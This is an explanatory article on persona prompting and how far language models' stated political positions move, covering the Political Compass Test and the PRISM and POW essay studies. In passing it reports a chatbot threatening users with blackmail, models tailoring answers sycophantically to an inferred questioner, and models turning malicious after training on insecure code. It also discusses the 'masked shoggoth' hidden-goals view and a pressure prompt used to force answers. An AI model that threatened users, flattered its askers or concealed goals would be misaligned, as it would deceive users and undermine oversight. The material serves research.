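# Persona prompting and the range of positions a language model will state

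## Personas, default answers and political questionnaires

Persona prompting means instructing a language model to answer as a described person or as the holder of a named ideology. A researcher might tell a chatbot to reply as a retired farmer from Ohio, or as a right-wing authoritarian, and then ask it to respond to a list of political propositions. Since about 2023, researchers have compared such answers with those the same model gives without an assigned role, in order to map the political positions it will state, including positions its training may discourage.

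### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, including books, news, forum posts and computer code. At each point in the text, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable.

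This procedure does not mark any author's politics as correct. The text comes from millions of people who disagree with one another, and a model that predicts both Marxist pamphlets and editorials against the minimum wage well has learned a good deal about how both kinds of writer argue. Researchers call the result of this stage a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so if given the opening lines of a speech for lower taxes, it will usually write more of that speech.

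A base model makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers correct this in post-training. They train the model on examples of good replies. Then, in the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several outputs, and training makes outputs like the ones they preferred more likely. Post-training gives the model its helpful manner and sets what it declines to do. The model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training and can still write like the pamphleteer if asked.

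Persona instructions often go in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation begins. Usually the company running the service writes it and the user never sees it. It might tell the model to act as a travel agent's helper and keep its answers short. A system prompt doesn't permanently change the model, so deleting the text removes its effect. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, point out that software can also compile such instructions from a user's history. In their experiments, they replaced the default system prompt with descriptions of ideological characters. These were 70 to 250 words long and written in the second person ("You believe...") so that the model would answer as the character rather than talk about it.

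### One proposition, three answers

Here is an invented illustration. The proposition is "The state should be able to close newspapers that stir up unrest."

With no persona, a model might state this default position: "Disagree. A free press matters most when tensions are high, though the law can punish direct incitement."

Now the researcher adds an instruction to answer as an economic left-wing authoritarian. The same model might write, "Strongly agree. The newspapers belong to the rich, and a workers' state cannot leave such a weapon in their hands." The instruction gives the model an extreme persona, one at an edge or corner of a political scale.

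Or the model might decline: "I can't argue for closing newspapers, but I can explain how governments have defended it."

The first two outputs each take a stance on the proposition. "Stated position" is a convenient name for such a stance because it leaves open what lies behind it. The third output has no stance to score. Counting it as neutral would be a mistake, since refusing to play a part is different from stating a moderate opinion. Bućan and colleagues leave refusals out of the score for that reason.

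### The Political Compass Test

Many of these studies draw their propositions from the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire. Its makers, The Political Compass, say they began the project in 2001 in reaction to the single left-right scale, which they consider adequate for economics but misleading about everything else. They cite France's National Front, commonly called far right although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the French Socialists'. Their opposite example is Singapore, which has a very free economy under an authoritarian state.

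The test has two axes, each scored from -10 to +10. The economic axis runs from left (collective control of the economy) to right (free markets), and the social axis runs from libertarian (personal freedom first) to authoritarian (obedience to authority first). Left and libertarian are the negative ends. The two scores place a respondent at one point in a square with four quadrants.

The Political Compass Test places respondents according to their answers to 62 propositions. They can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but there is no neutral option. Bućan and colleagues used a related 70-item questionnaire that offers a neutral answer, and without a persona their seven models chose it about 38% of the time. One of them, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, chose it about 82% of the time. On the Political Compass Test, such a model has to agree or disagree, or else break the format.

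The website does not publish its scoring formula, but the formula turns out to be simple. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted them to the site and recorded the two scores that came back. They then fitted a linear model to most of these sets and tried it on the 50 they had kept aside. It reproduced the site's scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Each answer, in other words, is worth a fixed number of points, and the score is a sum:

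economic score = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here aᵢ is the answer to proposition i, and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points that answer adds or subtracts. The social score works the same way with its own weights. Many of the weights are zero. Debevc and colleagues found that 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither.

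A single economic proposition therefore carries more weight than a social one. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47. Over all 18 economic and 43 social propositions, these switches add up to about 20 points on each axis, the full width of the scale, so a respondent reaches a corner of the square only by giving the "strongly" answer, in the right direction, to practically every proposition. A model in an extreme persona that takes the requested side each time, but often with a plain "agree" or "disagree", will land well short of the corner.

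The test has weaknesses when used on models, including that results change with the wording of the instructions. Its centre also does not match the average opinion of any real public. Researchers kept using it mainly because others already had, which does at least make results comparable.

### From quizzes to personas

People began giving political tests to ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. Rozado (2023), in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, gave it 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish, and 14 of the 15 indicated left-leaning preferences. *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, a Manhattan Institute policy brief on the same work, adds a second experiment, in which further training that cost about $300 in computing was enough to produce a model that consistently gave right-leaning answers.

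Other groups soon reported results in the same direction. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties. According to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi in *POW* (2025), ChatGPT's answers in that study favoured flight taxes, rent controls and abortion rights, and were closest to the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) tested 24 models. On the Political Compass Test they averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis, which is clearly inside the libertarian-left quadrant but far from its extreme corner.

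In a separate line of work, researchers wanted the answers to vary. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model short descriptions of real American survey respondents and checked whether its answers resembled the respondents' own. If they did, a model might stand in for a sample of voters. The team had no particular interest in the model's default positions. Debevc and colleagues credit the study with showing that models can simulate demographic groups "with reasonable fidelity".

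Motoki and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer political questions as a supporter of one political side or the other, then compared those answers with its default ones. They concluded that the default answers leaned toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the United Kingdom. Persona studies of political range use the same basic design, but with more roles and more extreme ones.

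Recent studies still find default positions where the early studies did. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the test ten times to each of 26 models from a range of developers and found 96.3% of placements in the libertarian-left quadrant. The lean does not seem to come only from forcing models to choose from fixed answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at open-ended answers, recording which arguments a model included, which it put first and which it developed at length. All eight models fell in the same quadrant on all three measures.

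*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) names learning from human feedback as the likely cause of models' default political positions. It cites one finding that this training shifts a model's opinions toward those of liberal, higher-income groups, and another that base models start near the centre and move left as developers train them to follow instructions. The mix of texts in pre-training probably contributes too.

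Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, give good reason to doubt that a model has "default" answers, in the sense of answers that nothing in the prompt influences. They gave six leading models the usual questionnaires and varied only one introductory sentence, which said who was asking. Without that sentence, all six leaned left. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, five of the six moved to the right half of the Political Compass Test. The answers changed little when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

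Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models who they thought was asking the unmarked questions. In 94% of the replies, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one that Democrats favour. A model's report about its own reasons is weak evidence of what goes on inside it, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports only as behaviour. But the shift in the answers doesn't depend on those reports. Anyone who repeats the test will find the same default position, but it is an answer to a particular imagined questioner. It is therefore one of several positions a model can take, and it would be odd to treat it as the model's true opinion.

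### From a point to a window

A single pair of coordinates leaves out a good deal even when the measurement is sound, partly because it is an average. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that a model with a moderate overall score could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. They also argue that a model has a family of response patterns rather than a single underlying ideology for a test to estimate, and that the role and instructions select among these patterns.

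The other omission, a practical one, is how far instructions can move a model from its default position. Two models can share a default, but one may keep to it when instructed otherwise while the other states whatever position the system prompt calls for. That difference is probably more important than the default itself to anyone who uses these systems or worries about who controls them.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi borrowed the Overton window from political science to describe a range of positions. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s while working for the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections could still influence policy. His colleague Lehman (2009) recalls that Overton lined up all the possible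 policies on an issue from less free to more free, and drew the line vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. The window is the stretch of neighbouring policies on that line that is politically acceptable at a given time, and politicians who want to keep their seats stay inside it.

The Mackinac Center's own example is schooling. At one end of the line, the government has no role in education, and at the other, every child attends a federal school. Almost no American politician supports either. They argue about policies in between, such as vouchers, charter schools and rules for homeschooling. The window can move, widen or shrink as public attitudes change. For example, national prohibition of alcohol was once inside it but is now far outside.

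For a language model, the window is the region of a political scale that the model's stated positions cover across a set of personas. The default position is one point in that region. To find the region's edges, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had models write essays in extreme personas from all sides of the political compass. They reasoned that a model with knowledge of the test should be able to express each view unless its training prevents it.

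The analogy is loose in one respect. Voters keep a politician inside Overton's window, and a politician outside it generally knows the consequences, but a model has no electorate. When a model fails to produce a convincing left-wing authoritarian, its developers may have trained it to avoid such views, or it may be poor at imitating them. Both can produce the same coordinates.

This leaves three questions. The first is how wide a range of positions models will state, and whether that range differs much between models. The second is whether training, lack of skill or the questionnaire limits the range. The third, and hardest, is whether the range shows anything the model itself holds. Some researchers suspect that a model has latent views, meaning stances that exist independently of its assigned role, and that the right persona might bring them out. The alternative is that a persona only produces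 a character, in which case a model that writes fluently as a left-wing authoritarian shows only that it has learned how such people write.

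## What an answer given in role could show

A model given the persona of an economically left-wing authoritarian strongly agrees that the state may close newspapers. The instruction clearly caused the answer, but there are four main readings of what the answer reveals. On the hidden-view reading, the model already leaned that way, and the role brought out a view that post-training had suppressed. On the character reading, the model plays whatever part the text calls for and has no view of its own. On the more cautious capability reading, the answer shows only that the model can produce such text. On the resistance reading, the personas a model fails to play convincingly are what reveal its own leanings.

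### A view that training has hidden

In February 2023 Microsoft added a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine, and users soon coaxed the chatbot into threatening them with blackmail and declaring its love. Such episodes can seem to show what a model is really like beneath its polite manner. Few researchers explicitly make this claim about political personas, though their wording sometimes implies it. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, for instance, write that having a model compose essays reveals its "latent positions", which suggests that the positions existed beforehand.

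The strongest version of the hidden-view reading is called the masked shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it without endorsing it. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On this view, the language model is an agent with alien goals that plays the helpful assistant much as an actor plays Hamlet. An actor could make Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, and the shoggoth could likewise change the assistant's answers to serve its own goals, or stop playing the assistant altogether.

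Even if this were true, an answer in role would be poor evidence of the shoggoth's politics, because an agent that plays an assistant for its own reasons could also have its own reasons for playing an authoritarian. Marks and colleagues also report an observation that counts against the stronger versions of this view. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model continued as if the text came from the middle of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would, and showed no sign of goals of its own.

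The hidden-view reading also assumes that when training suppresses an answer, the view behind it survives in the model. An example from Marks and colleagues shows why it might not. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows of nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is concealing anything. Similarly, a model that stops defending press censorship after post-training could be playing a character who hides that view or one who doesn't hold it.

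### Characters with no view beneath them

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a base model continuing something like a script, made up of a short description of an assistant, some sample dialogue and then the user's words. The model continues the script plausibly, with what someone who fits the description would probably say. If the conversation takes a strange turn, the plausible continuation changes and so does the character. The training text is full of rejected lovers and rebellious computers, so Bing's chatbot had many such characters to play. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down" and deny that the base model has any "true authentic voice", but they accept that such episodes show what kinds of character it can support.

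They compare the model to an improviser who has not yet settled who the character is. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is asked to think of an object but does not commit to one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A political persona leaves similar gaps. The label "economic left-wing authoritarian" settles many propositions, but it gives little indication of a view on astrology, which the Political Compass Test also covers. There the model is probably making up a detail of the character, and it may make up a different one on a second run.

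Shanahan and colleagues allow that the character a model plays can have beliefs of a sort. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. The researchers attribute that belief to the character, a well-informed person in 2018, and not to the model.

Their argument is about base models, however, and they say the effect of later training on it is unclear. This is a serious gap here, because nearly all the models in political persona studies have been post-trained.

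### The assistant as one of the characters

Marks and colleagues extend the account to finished assistants with a proposal called the persona selection model. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters, because continuing a story or a forum argument takes some grasp of what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant.

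The formal version of the persona selection model treats post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pre-training leaves many hypotheses open, including that the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example raises the probability of the hypotheses under which its reply was likely and lowers the probability of the others. A range of possible Assistants still remains after post-training, so the text of a conversation can affect which one appears.

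This explains why a model that researchers had trained to use archaic bird names answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, even saying that the United States has 38 states. Most people who used those names lived then, so the training was evidence for a nineteenth-century character.

The persona selection model may fit the evidence too easily, though. One commenter objected that it would have explained many of the supporting findings equally well had they come out the other way. One such finding is that models became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed harmless would also have counted as support. Marks replied that the code in question looked deliberately bad, and that nobody could have explained the opposite result for the birds. The commenter largely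 conceded the point about the birds but not the one about the code. Successful predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

If the persona selection model is roughly right, a model with no assigned persona still answers as a character, the Assistant, so its default position is the Assistant's position. Displacement, the distance between the default position and the position stated under an assigned persona, is then a distance between the positions of two characters. The Assistant is still a special case, because developers put great effort into shaping it and it is the character most users meet.

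In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement inside three models. They recorded internal activity while the models played 275 roles, then looked for the main direction along which the recordings differed. The default assistant lay at one extreme, near roles such as evaluator and consultant, while bards and ghosts lay toward the other. They found much the same direction in the one base model they checked. They conclude that post-training steers a model toward one region of this space of roles but "only loosely tethers" it there.

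The Assistant's traits may also affect how the model writes other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. One explanation is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. If so, a model playing an authoritarian is still partly playing the Assistant. But the result is also consistent with the shoggoth view, on which the language model itself has acquired the preferences.

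### Whose belief it would be

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a person in a chat is addressing a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. He rejects the view that the person is addressing the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. He describes the thread as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition: a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. This leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment.

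A persona study usually starts a new conversation for each role, so on this account each conversation involves a different quasi-agent. One quasi-believes that the state may close newspapers, and another, in the default conversation, quasi-believes the opposite. The two disagree, but neither is inconsistent. It also becomes unclear what it means to ask what the model itself thinks, because on this account the model never took part in the conversation.

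Congdon objects that telling a model to play a villain reverses the quasi-beliefs at once. In his view, a state that a single prompt can reverse is better described as a context-dependent prediction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this kind of argument the robustness strategy, in which critics try to undercut the case for a mind by showing that the humanlike behaviour does not carry over reliably to new situations. The objection is strong against crediting a model with political convictions. It is weaker against Chalmers's own claim when each role has its own thread, but stronger when the instruction arrives mid-conversation, because the same thread then continues with reversed quasi-beliefs.

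Chalmers nevertheless thinks the Assistant has a different status from other roles. The post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him from a Twitter debate: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." The distinction is like the one between an actor who plays a doctor and a person who works as one. Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, asked what the model is doing when it continues a transcript in the voice of John F. Kennedy. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, yet this case looks much like that of the Assistant. If Chalmers is right, a default position belongs to the model in a way that a position stated in role does not. If Lindsey's comparison holds, the main difference is how much the model has been trained in each role.

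### What a model can do and what it fails to do

The capability reading is easy to confuse with the character reading, on which there is no view beneath the roles. Many people could accept both, but someone can hold the capability reading and leave that question open, claiming only that fluent answers in role are no evidence either way. For some purposes, it is enough to know what a model can write. A government worried about mass-produced propaganda needs to know whether a model can produce it, and the model's sincerity hardly matters.

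A model's failure to argue for a position in role is weaker evidence about its capability than success would be, because reluctance and lack of skill can look the same. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe most of their models as "unwilling or unable" to argue for authoritarian positions. Rewording the request may help distinguish the two, because an unwilling model might then argue the position fluently.

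Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's method relies on models following the persona they receive. This looks like a weakness, but they reply that the models' unfaithfulness "was exactly the point of this study". Their reasoning is sensible, because the instruction is enough to explain why a model states the position its persona asked for, but if the model states something milder, or something on the other side, it must have contributed something itself.

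But that contribution may not be a political disposition. The model may have misunderstood the label, it may write moderately in every role, or the scorer may have misjudged the essay. Even a real disposition could reflect a company's policy on acceptable content, which is worth knowing about but is not a view about newspapers.

### Separating the persona from the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, a study of models that play characters in simulated stories, write the two influences as a product:

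P(answer | persona, context) ∝ q(answer) × w(answer)

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for an answer, and w is the model's tendency to give that answer whatever the persona. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the probabilities.

Take an invented case in which a persona calls strongly for "agree", and two models receive it.

| | Agree | Disagree | Refuse |
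|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's call, q | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model A's willingness, w | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Model A, q × w | 0.180 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| **Model A's answers in role** | **82%** | **16%** | **2%** |
| Model B's willingness, w | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Model B, q × w | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| **Model B's answers in role** | **27%** | **58%** | **15%** |

In both models, the persona multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing by 18. Model A starts at odds of 2 to 7 and ends at about 5 to 1. Model B starts at 1 to 39, so with the persona it still disagrees about twice as often as it agrees.

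Without a persona, the two models look similar. They disagree 70% and 78% of the time, so a questionnaire that records only the most common answer would give them the same default position. They differ in how unlikely they were to answer "agree" without a persona, which a single default answer doesn't show.

A researcher who has only Model B's answers in role cannot tell whether the model has leanings of its own. The 27% could come from a reluctant model under a strong persona, but a model equally willing to give any of the three answers would produce the same figures under a persona that called for those answers in the proportions 27, 58 and 15. In general, multiplying q for any answer by some number and dividing w for that answer by the same number changes nothing observable. Obedience is no easier to interpret, because in about three-quarters of the choices that Zhang and colleagues examined,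 the default action was already acceptable under the persona.

Comparisons can separate q from w. If a researcher removes the persona, q becomes roughly flat and the answers show w. If two models receive the same persona, q cancels out, so the ratio between their odds of agreeing over disagreeing comes entirely from w. Model A's odds are about 11 times Model B's. If one model receives several personas, w cancels out and the differences between its answers show q.

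Opposite personas are useful too. If another persona calls for "disagree" as strongly as the original called for "agree", and both models answer "disagree" about 98% of the time, then Model B follows the new persona almost perfectly but the original only about a quarter of the time. A model that is generally poor at playing roles would fail with both personas, so this difference is better evidence for the resistance reading than a single failure.

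The assumptions behind these comparisons may not hold for real prompts. A left-wing authoritarian persona has the same q in two models only if both models associate the same answers with such a person. w stays constant across personas only if a model is as willing to defend censorship when playing a villain in a novel as when playing an ordinary voter, which seems doubtful.

Removing the persona still leaves context that can shape the answer. Zhang and colleagues keep the character's name, location and memories, because otherwise the action would make no sense, and they describe what remains as the model's assistant default given those facts. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models can infer an audience even from a bare question, taking the unnamed asker for a researcher. On the persona selection model, w largely reflects what the Assistant would say. It is a property of the model in the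 sense that it persists across roles, but that alone doesn't make it a conviction.

### What each reading predicts

All four readings can accommodate the newspaper answer. They lead to different expectations about other evidence.

| Reading | Questionnaires | Measurements inside the model | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden view | One position recurs under many unrelated prompts, including prompts that name no ideology | Signs of the view are present by default, while the Assistant states something else | The model acts on the view when no role calls for it |
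| Character | Positions follow the description in any direction and disappear with it | Political stances change with the role, and none persists across roles | Actions fit the current character and change when the conversation rewrites it |
| Capability | The range grows with skill, and failures cluster on ideologies the model knows poorly | The model represents what holders of an ideology would say, which leaves endorsement open | No firm prediction, since good imitation in words may not extend to action |
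| Resistance | Answers fall short in a consistent direction across personas, and the pattern differs between models | Traits of the Assistant stay active in role, especially where the model falls short | Different characters share a tendency that none of their descriptions asks for |

A wide range of answers on a questionnaire does little to show whether a model has a hidden view or is playing a set of characters. A better test would loosen the model's restrictions without naming an ideology, then check whether its answers shift to the same position each time. Regenerating each answer several times also helps. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model's regenerated answers vary when it is making something up, but stay nearly the same when it is repeating information stored in training. A stable answer could still come from a stereotype rather than a conviction, but an answer that changes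 with every run is unlikely to reflect a hidden view.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measure whether a model is playing a character or realizing one. They use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. A model prompted to answer as Darwin will state that light travels through an invisible ether, which is false but which Darwin would have accepted. If the model is only playing Darwin, the probe should still classify the statement as false, and if it has realized him, the probe's output should move toward true. Persona prompts changed what the tested models said but had little effect on the probe's output.

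That result fits the character reading, but it only partly applies to politics. Whether the ether exists is a question of fact, while "The state should be able to close newspapers" is a judgement about what should happen, and a model may not represent it as either true or false. An unchanged reading from a truth probe therefore cannot rule out a political leaning.

A model's conduct in role matters in its own right, because a model with access to email or a bank account can do real damage, whatever explains its behavior. As evidence about views, conduct is ambiguous in the same way as the coin flips. If one model plays a revolutionary, a banker and a priest, and all three are oddly cautious, the shared caution comes from the model. It could still be a trait of the Assistant carrying over into the other roles or a preference of the language model itself, and the characters would behave the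 same way in either case.

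## Essays written under extreme personas

To map a model's window, a researcher has to get it to take a side on all 62 propositions, both with and without a persona. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) did this in *PRISM* by asking 21 models from seven companies for essays. A year later, in *POW*, they repeated the exercise with 27 models and calculated how much of the political compass each one covered.

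### From a proposition to a position

The alternative, simply asking a model for its views, often fails. When Rozado asked ChatGPT about its political preferences in 2023, it replied that as an AI it had none. Researchers then listed the possible answers and told models to pick one, but newer models often still declined. Röttger and colleagues (2024), whose work Azzopardi and Moshfeghi review, told models that the questioner's grandmother would die if they didn't choose. Some older and smaller models then answered at least 75% of the time, but the GPT-4 series answered no more than about 20%.

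Students and speechwriters often ask chatbots for one-sided essays, and a model can argue for a wealth tax without presenting that view as its own. An essay also includes reasons for its position, so anyone who doubts its rating can read the text.

The name PRISM is short for Preference Revelation through Indirect Stimulus Methodology. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose a questionnaire. Both studies use the Political Compass Test.
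2. Choose a model.
3. Give the model a persona, or none. Four of the eight personas sit at the corners of the compass, such as "left-wing authoritarian", and four sit at the middle of an edge, such as plain "authoritarian".
4. Ask for a short essay on each proposition. Without a persona, the request ends "Pick one side and argue for or against it." With one, it opens "You are a", followed by the label, and ends "Pick the side that aligns with your role and argue for it."
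5. Have an assessor rate the stance of each essay. The assessor can be a person, but in both studies it is another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It can answer "neutral" or "refusal" as well as the four options of the test.
6. Turn the ratings into points and add them up to get an economic and a social score.
7. Repeat with the other personas.
8. Plot the default position and the positions stated in role. The latter outline the window.

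Each model writes 62 essays in each of nine conditions, or 558 in all. The 21 models in the 2024 study wrote 11,718 essays.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi print some of the essays on one proposition, "Our race has many superior qualities compared with other races." Claude 2.1 refused to write about it. A Qwen model was told to pick a side but produced a balanced essay that called the matter complex. Cohere's Command R argued strongly against the proposition. GPT-3.5 Turbo argued strongly in favour, but it interpreted "our race" as the human race and praised humans' ability to adapt and cooperate. Its essay was still rated "strongly agree", so it received the same score as a racist essay would have.

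### Essays compared with direct questions

In the 2024 study, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also asked the same models about the propositions directly, with a list of answers to choose from. On average, the models refused 13% of the time when asked directly and 1% of the time when asked for an essay. Eight of the 21 models had a refusal rate of zero with both methods. Claude 2.1's rate fell the most, from 83% to 1%.

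Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also report that essays produced fewer neutral ratings than direct questions, 6% against 9%. Their figures for the individual models don't support this. Averaged over the 21 models, the neutral rate is 10.3% for essays and 8.8% for direct questions. Much of the excess is due to Claude 2.1, which wrote neutral essays 52% of the time. Without it, the averages are nearly equal, at 8.3% for essays and 8.8% for direct questions.

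Essays still left fewer propositions without a stance. The combined share of refusals and neutral ratings fell from about 22% when models were asked directly to about 11% in essays. But for some models, a refusal seems to have become a balanced essay rather than an argument. Claude 2.1's neutral rate rose from 9% to 52% as its refusals disappeared, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from zero to 29%. GPT-4, by contrast, was neutral or refused 63% of the time when asked directly, but took a side in 96% of its essays.

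The two methods give only partly consistent results. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the essay scores and the direct scores was 0.83 on the economic axis and 0.56 on the social axis. Squaring these figures shows that one set of scores accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other on the economic axis and 31% on the social axis. A model's social score from direct questions is therefore a rather poor predictor of its social score from essays.

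Azzopardi and Moshfeghi attribute the discrepancy to the different numbers of refusals and neutral ratings, and they consider the essay scores more accurate. Fewer refusals and neutral ratings do make for a better estimate, but the two methods may not measure the same thing, since choosing "agree" from a list and arguing one side of a question for three paragraphs may be different behaviours. Nobody has an independent measure of a model's position to check either method against.

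### The area of a window

The compass is 20 units wide and 20 high, so it covers 400 square units. *POW* measures a window's size as the percentage of that area it covers.

Suppose that a model's four corner personas land at (-8, -8), (4, -4), (6, 5) and (-2, 3). These are invented figures. The first number in each pair is the economic score and the second is the social score. The area of a shape with straight sides follows from its corners, taken in order around the edge:

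area = ½ × |(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₄ − x₄y₃) + (x₄y₁ − x₁y₄)|

| Side | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (-8, -8) to (4, -4) | (-8)(-4) − (4)(-8) | 64 |
| (4, -4) to (6, 5) | (4)(5) − (6)(-4) | 44 |
| (6, 5) to (-2, 3) | (6)(3) − (-2)(5) | 28 |
| (-2, 3) to (-8, -8) | (-2)(-8) − (-8)(3) | 40 |

The results add up to 176. Half of that is 88 square units, and 88 out of 400 is 22%.

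With eight personas, a researcher must also choose how to draw the outline, and Azzopardi and Moshfeghi do not say in the article how they drew theirs. Suppose the same model's plain "right-wing" persona lands at (2, 0), inside the shape. An outline stretched around the outermost points, like a rubber band, still covers 22% of the compass. An outline that joins the personas in their order around the compass has to cut inward to (2, 0), which shrinks the window to 75 square units, or just under 19%.

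Area can also understate the range of a model's positions. If a model's left-wing personas were always libertarian and its right-wing personas always authoritarian, all its positions could fall on the diagonal between (-8, -8) and (8, 8). Its window would then be 0%, even though its positions ranged from the far left to the far right. A small window can therefore mean either that a model's positions hardly vary or that they vary widely along a single line.

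### Wide and narrow windows

For the 2025 study, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi collected over 17,000 essays. The windows of the 27 models run from 0.3% to 67.5% of the square, with a median of 29%. Eight models covered more than half (the article's text says seven, but its table shows eight). Here are some contrasting cases:

| Model | Default economic score | Default social score | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
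| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -5.1 | -5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | -6.2 | -6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | -0.4 | -3.2 | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | -0.6 | -0.5 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | -0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3% |

A model's default position is a poor predictor of the width of its window. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both start near the centre, less than a point apart on either axis, yet GPT-4's window is eight times as large. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the more left-libertarian defaults, so a questionnaire given without personas would have made it look like one of the more partisan models. Yet its window is the widest in the study.

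A window's area doesn't show where it lies, either. GPT-4 Turbo and OpenThinker both cover 53.5% of the square, but Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, who group OpenThinker with DeepSeek's models, describe OpenAI's windows as leaning heavily libertarian and OpenThinker's as mostly authoritarian.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi count a score beyond 7.5 in either direction as extreme. By that standard, few models reached the left-authoritarian, right-authoritarian or right-libertarian corners, but most could reach the left-libertarian one. The 2024 study had already found the left-authoritarian and right-libertarian corners empty, though several models moved some way towards the right-authoritarian one. Among individual models, Gemini 1.0 Pro stayed near the centre when told to be economically right-wing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro barely crossed into the authoritarian half.

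Azzopardi and Moshfeghi suggest in *PRISM* that some models conflate the two axes, treating anyone on the economic left as socially liberal and anyone on the right as authoritarian. That would explain the two missing corners even if the model isn't avoiding those positions. It would also stretch the window along the diagonal, so its area would understate the model's range.

Newer models often had wider windows. Meta's grew from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 14.8% for Llama 3 and 50.6% for Llama 4, and OpenAI's grew with every release in the study, from 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for GPT-5-mini. Alibaba was an exception, since Qwen 3 covered only 21.4%, compared with 51.8% for an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

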